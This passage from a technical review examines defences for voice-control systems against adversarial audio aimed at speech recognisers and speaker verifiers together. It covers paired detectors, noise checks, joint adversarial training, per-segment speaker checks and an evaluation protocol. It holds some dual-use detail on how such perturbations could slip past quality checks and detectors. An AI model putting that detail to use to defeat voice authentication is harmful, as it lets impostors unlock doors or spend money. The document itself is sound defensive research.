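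Counting characters can also miss a dangerous change. Suppose an attack turns "lock the door" into "unlock the door", and processing restores the original. The transcripts from before and after processing differ by two characters out of 15, or 13%. Kühne and colleagues built a similar detector from their diffusion purifier and set its threshold at 57%, so it would not flag this recording. A voice control system could avoid the problem by comparing the commands each transcript would trigger instead of the characters.

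The 2023 overview by Wu and colleagues describes another design for speaker verification with two verifiers. Attackers can reach the first but not the second, which is more robust. The system flags a recording if the two disagree. A second speech recogniser could check the transcript in the same way. The method depends on perturbations not transferring from the first model to the second, but DUAP transferred to every speaker model in its tests.

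### What two detectors cost honest users

Suppose the speaker detector and the transcript detector each flag 1% of genuine recordings, independently of each other. If the system acts on an alarm from either one, the combined false-alarm rate is

$$1 - (1-0.01)^2 = 1.99\%$$

If two detectors each wrongly reject 1% of genuine recordings, together they reject between 1% and 2%. The total could be as low as 1% if a poor microphone triggers both detectors on the same recordings. If the detectors' errors are independent, the designer would have to set each to about 0.5% to keep the total at 1%, which would let more attacks through.

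If one login in 10,000 is an attack, a million logins would produce nearly 20,000 false alarms and about 97 true ones, assuming the relevant detector catches 96.6% of attacks, as PnP-Diff does. About one alarm in 200 would be real, half the share with a single detector.

The system could instead act only when both detectors respond. If their false alarms were independent, both would respond to 0.01% of genuine recordings, and about half of all alarms would be real if each detector caught 96.6% of dual-task attacks. But an attack on one model would usually trigger only one detector, and such attacks are the best reason to protect both models. A mild response when either detector is triggered, such as asking for a PIN, suits these attacks better.

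Current transcript detectors would probably flag far more than 1% of genuine commands. The diffusion detector of Kühne and colleagues caught 94% to 98% of attacks but also flagged 19% to 24% of genuine recordings. Combining its 23% false alarm rate for long sentences with a speaker detector's 1% rate would mean flagging 23.8% of genuine commands. A stricter threshold would lower that rate but miss more attacks. The detector also took 8.4 seconds to check a sentence of six to seven seconds on a consumer graphics card.

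WaveGuard scored perfectly against chosen-phrase attacks, but on only 100 recordings. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 100 genuine recordings, so the test cannot establish a rate as low as 1%, let alone 0.1%.

### A detector trained on one task and tried on the other

A classifier that recognises adversarial audio without using either model's output might defend both tasks. In *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested how well one such classifier would generalise. They trained an x-vector network to distinguish attacks the way it would normally distinguish speakers. The network produces ten numbers for each recording, which the researchers call an attack signature. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work to help identify the tools behind an attack.

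The network was trained on genuine speech and eight kinds of attack on speaker identification, with a separate label for each. It correctly labelled 90.2% of recordings in a test with new attacks of the same kinds and, without retraining, 84.6% in a test with attacks on speaker verification. It mislabelled 1.2% of genuine recordings as attacks in the first test and 5.9% in the second.

On attacks against speech recognition, accuracy fell to 5%, below the 11% expected from choosing among nine labels at random. The network classified about half of the attacked recordings as genuine. When Villalba and colleagues fitted a new classifier to the same signatures, using 100 recordings from the speech-recognition test, accuracy rose to 50% across five labels.

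The paper concludes that the signatures carry over to speech recognition. They do contain some useful information, since accuracy was above the 20% expected from guessing among five labels. But the refitted classifier would be unusable as a detector, because it labelled 69% of genuine recordings as attacks. Training used YouTube speech and the speech-recognition test used audiobooks, so some of the failure may come from unfamiliar recordings rather than the change of task. A test on one collection with attacks on both tasks would separate the two causes.

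Unfamiliar attacks were a problem even within speaker identification. When the researchers left the Carlini–Wagner attacks out of training, the system had an EER of 37.3% at telling them from everything it had seen, including genuine speech, and 19% with genuine speech excluded. *AdvEst* (2022) reduced the error for unknown attacks to about 9% by using a denoiser to estimate the perturbation and then classifying that estimate alone. *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification* (2024) added a detector that only separates attacked from genuine recordings, and tried to identify which of four models an attack had targeted. Both follow-ups covered only speaker identification, so the 2021 experiment still comes closest to testing a detector on both tasks.

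### Loud perturbations and a quality check

DUAP's perturbation is 7 dB above the speech, far louder than any in the 2026 purifier tests on ECAPA-TDNN. A defence that worked in those tests could fail completely against it.

A system could reject recordings with too much noise before either model processes them. Without a clean copy for comparison, it would have to estimate the noise level from the pauses or with a trained model. A limit of 5 dB, for example, should catch DUAP easily if the estimate is reasonably accurate. It would also reject some honest users in cars and busy kitchens, though a recogniser may well transcribe their speech incorrectly anyway.

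The check should run before the purifier, because purifiers add noise. In the 2026 tests, the noise added at σ = 0.01 was about 12 dB below the speech. The two defences leave a gap, because a perturbation at that level would pass a 5 dB limit and be as strong as the noise meant to mask it. The loudest attack in those tests, FAKEBOB, was about 25 dB below the speech, so nobody knows how well the purifiers work between 5 and 25 dB.

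Villalba and colleagues also trained a version of their network to estimate how loud a perturbation is, and its estimates carried over to speech recognition much better than the attack labels did. For perturbations between 0 and 40 dB below the speech, the estimate was within 10 dB of the true level for more than 88% of recordings. This version could help defend speech recognition, but it misclassified 18% of genuine recordings as attacked.

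Another weakness of a universal perturbation is that the attacker adds the same sound every time, so a service that has captured one copy can search for it in later recordings. The attacker can compute a new one, but then loses some of the convenience of a universal attack.

None of this would stop a quiet dual-task attack, and such an attack may be possible even though DUAP is loud. Sun and colleagues found that the speech goal took up most of the perturbation's strength. When they dropped that goal, the perturbation was 3.3 dB weaker than the speech but still made the speaker models name the target 82.1% of the time. DUAP also has to work on any recording and on models its makers cannot inspect. Prescott and colleagues instead computed a separate perturbation for each recording with full access to the recogniser, and a limit of 0.005 of full scale was enough to raise Whisper's WER to 76.78%.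 If the gradients for the two tasks are nearly at right angles, as Sun and colleagues measured, a white-box attacker might need only about 3 dB more to make the same progress on both, which a quality check would not detect.

When an attacker wants to block the owner's command, rejecting the recording achieves the attacker's goal. A quality check or detector can deny access to an intruder, but if it blocks the owner, the system can only show the reason and offer another way to gain access.

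### Training both models on adversarial recordings

Researchers have trained speech recognisers and speaker models on adversarial recordings separately. A joint version would look for perturbations that harm both:

$$\min_{\theta_w,\,\theta_s}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; L_w(x+\delta;\,\theta_w) + \lambda L_s(x+\delta;\,\theta_s)\right]$$

$L_w$ is the recogniser's loss on the true words, $L_s$ is the speaker model's loss on the true speaker, and $\lambda$ balances them. This is a proposal with no published results.

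If one model is easier to fool, an attack on the sum can raise the total by concentrating on that model, and the other then trains on recordings that hardly challenge it. Attackers who need to fool only one model would also devote the whole perturbation to it. Training should therefore include attacks on the words alone and on the speaker alone as well as attacks on both. With ten-step attacks, this takes about 23 passes through each model for every recording, compared with about 11 for adversarial training on one task. Of the 23, ten are for the model's own attack, ten for the joint attack and three for learning from the results.

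If the two models share no parameters, training them together adds little beyond the joint attacks. Joint training makes more sense when one network processes the audio for both tasks. Suitable networks already exist. Bai and colleagues note that researchers now use wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM to extract features for speaker verification, and wav2vec 2.0 is also one of the two recognisers in the codec tests. A designer could attach a transcription layer and a speaker layer to the same network and harden the shared part once.

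Sharing could also make the system easier to attack. A perturbation that disrupts the shared layers may disrupt everything that depends on them, so an attacker might fool both tasks with little more effort than fooling one. Sun and colleagues found nearly perpendicular gradients, but they measured them on separate models, and the result may not hold for a shared one. Measuring the same angle on a shared network would be an easy first experiment.

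### Tying the speaker to the command

The simplest measures don't involve adversarial perturbations at all. Three rules would keep an intruder from adding a command after the owner's wake word:

1. The speaker check uses the same stretch of audio from which the recogniser takes the command.
2. Every part of that stretch has to match the owner, not just the average.
3. An approval applies to that one command and expires at once.

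VAuth, the 2017 prototype that matches each stretch of speech to vibrations from the owner's throat, already took a similar approach. Text-dependent verification, which requires the user to speak a particular phrase, also checks the voice and the words together. It suits a fixed passphrase better than the open-ended requests people make to an assistant, and Bai and colleagues cite recent attacks on it.

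The second rule matters because of what Wu and colleagues call partially fake speech. An attacker takes a recording of the owner and replaces a word or two with synthetic speech, so most of the recording is genuine. Suppose the verifier accepts scores of 0.40 or more. In a four-word command, the owner's three words score 0.70 each and the inserted word scores 0.10. The average is 0.55, which passes, but the lowest score is below the threshold.

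Checking each part of a command separately makes the system more likely to reject the owner by mistake. If each of four checks wrongly rejected 2% of the owner's commands, independently of the others, 7.8% of those commands would fail. The rate for a single word could be much higher than 2%, because a fraction of a second of speech contains little information about the speaker's voice. A designer would have to check longer, overlapping stretches of speech or lower the acceptance threshold for each part.

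Another approach, described by Wu and colleagues, uses a network to find where a fake clip starts and ends in a recording, based on clues such as a break in the speech or a change in background noise. Their network came second in a 2022 contest with 33 teams. Other systems label short segments as genuine or fake. A detector trained only on synthetic clips may miss an inserted clip of another person's genuine speech, but checking the speaker in each part of the recording should catch it.

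These rules guarantee only that both checks examine the whole command. An impostor can still speak all of it with a perturbation that makes the verifier accept every part as the owner's voice. Any voice control system that opens doors or spends money should use these rules, but it also needs a robust verifier.

### How to test a joint defence

A fair test would run the complete system on one set of recordings and count what it does:

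1. Enrol a group of owners. On another day, have them and a group of impostors record a fixed list of commands that the system can carry out.
2. Set every threshold on separate genuine recordings and leave it there.
3. Choose a target command for each attack. The attack succeeds only if the system runs that command as the owner.
4. Attack the words alone, the speaker alone and both together, at several loudness levels from more than 30 dB below the speech to DUAP's level. Include random noise at each level as a control.
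5. Give the attacker the whole defence. For random defences, average the gradient over many draws. For codecs, use a close approximation of the codebook. Include the detectors in the attack's objective.
6. Repeat the strongest attacks through a loudspeaker in ordinary rooms.

The main result should be the joint success rate. For $N$ attacks, with target command $c_i$, transcribed command $\hat c_i$ and speaker score $s_i$, it is

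$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat c_i = c_i,\; s_i \ge \tau,\; \text{no alarm}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Separate success rates cannot replace this figure. If an attack produces the chosen command in 60% of recordings and passes the speaker check in 50%, both could happen in anywhere from 10% to 50% of recordings. An attacker who can try several methods on the same recording should count as successful if any of them works.

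Evaluations should measure blocking separately, as the share of the owner's commands that fail under attack. They should count the defence's refusals as failures, because otherwise a system that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Testers can measure how a defence affects genuine users by the share of the owner's commands that run correctly when there is no attack, the delay, and the number of extra PIN requests. They should report these separately for different accents, microphones and levels of background noise, since a defence can do well on average but repeatedly fail one group.

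The number of trials also matters. If none of 299 independent attacks succeeds, the testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate of those attacks is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 attacks, again with no successes.

A joint defence is only worth building if it also outperforms a system that runs the best available speaker defence and the best available speech defence separately, each on its own copy of the audio. Both systems should face the same attackers and be set to accept the same share of genuine commands.
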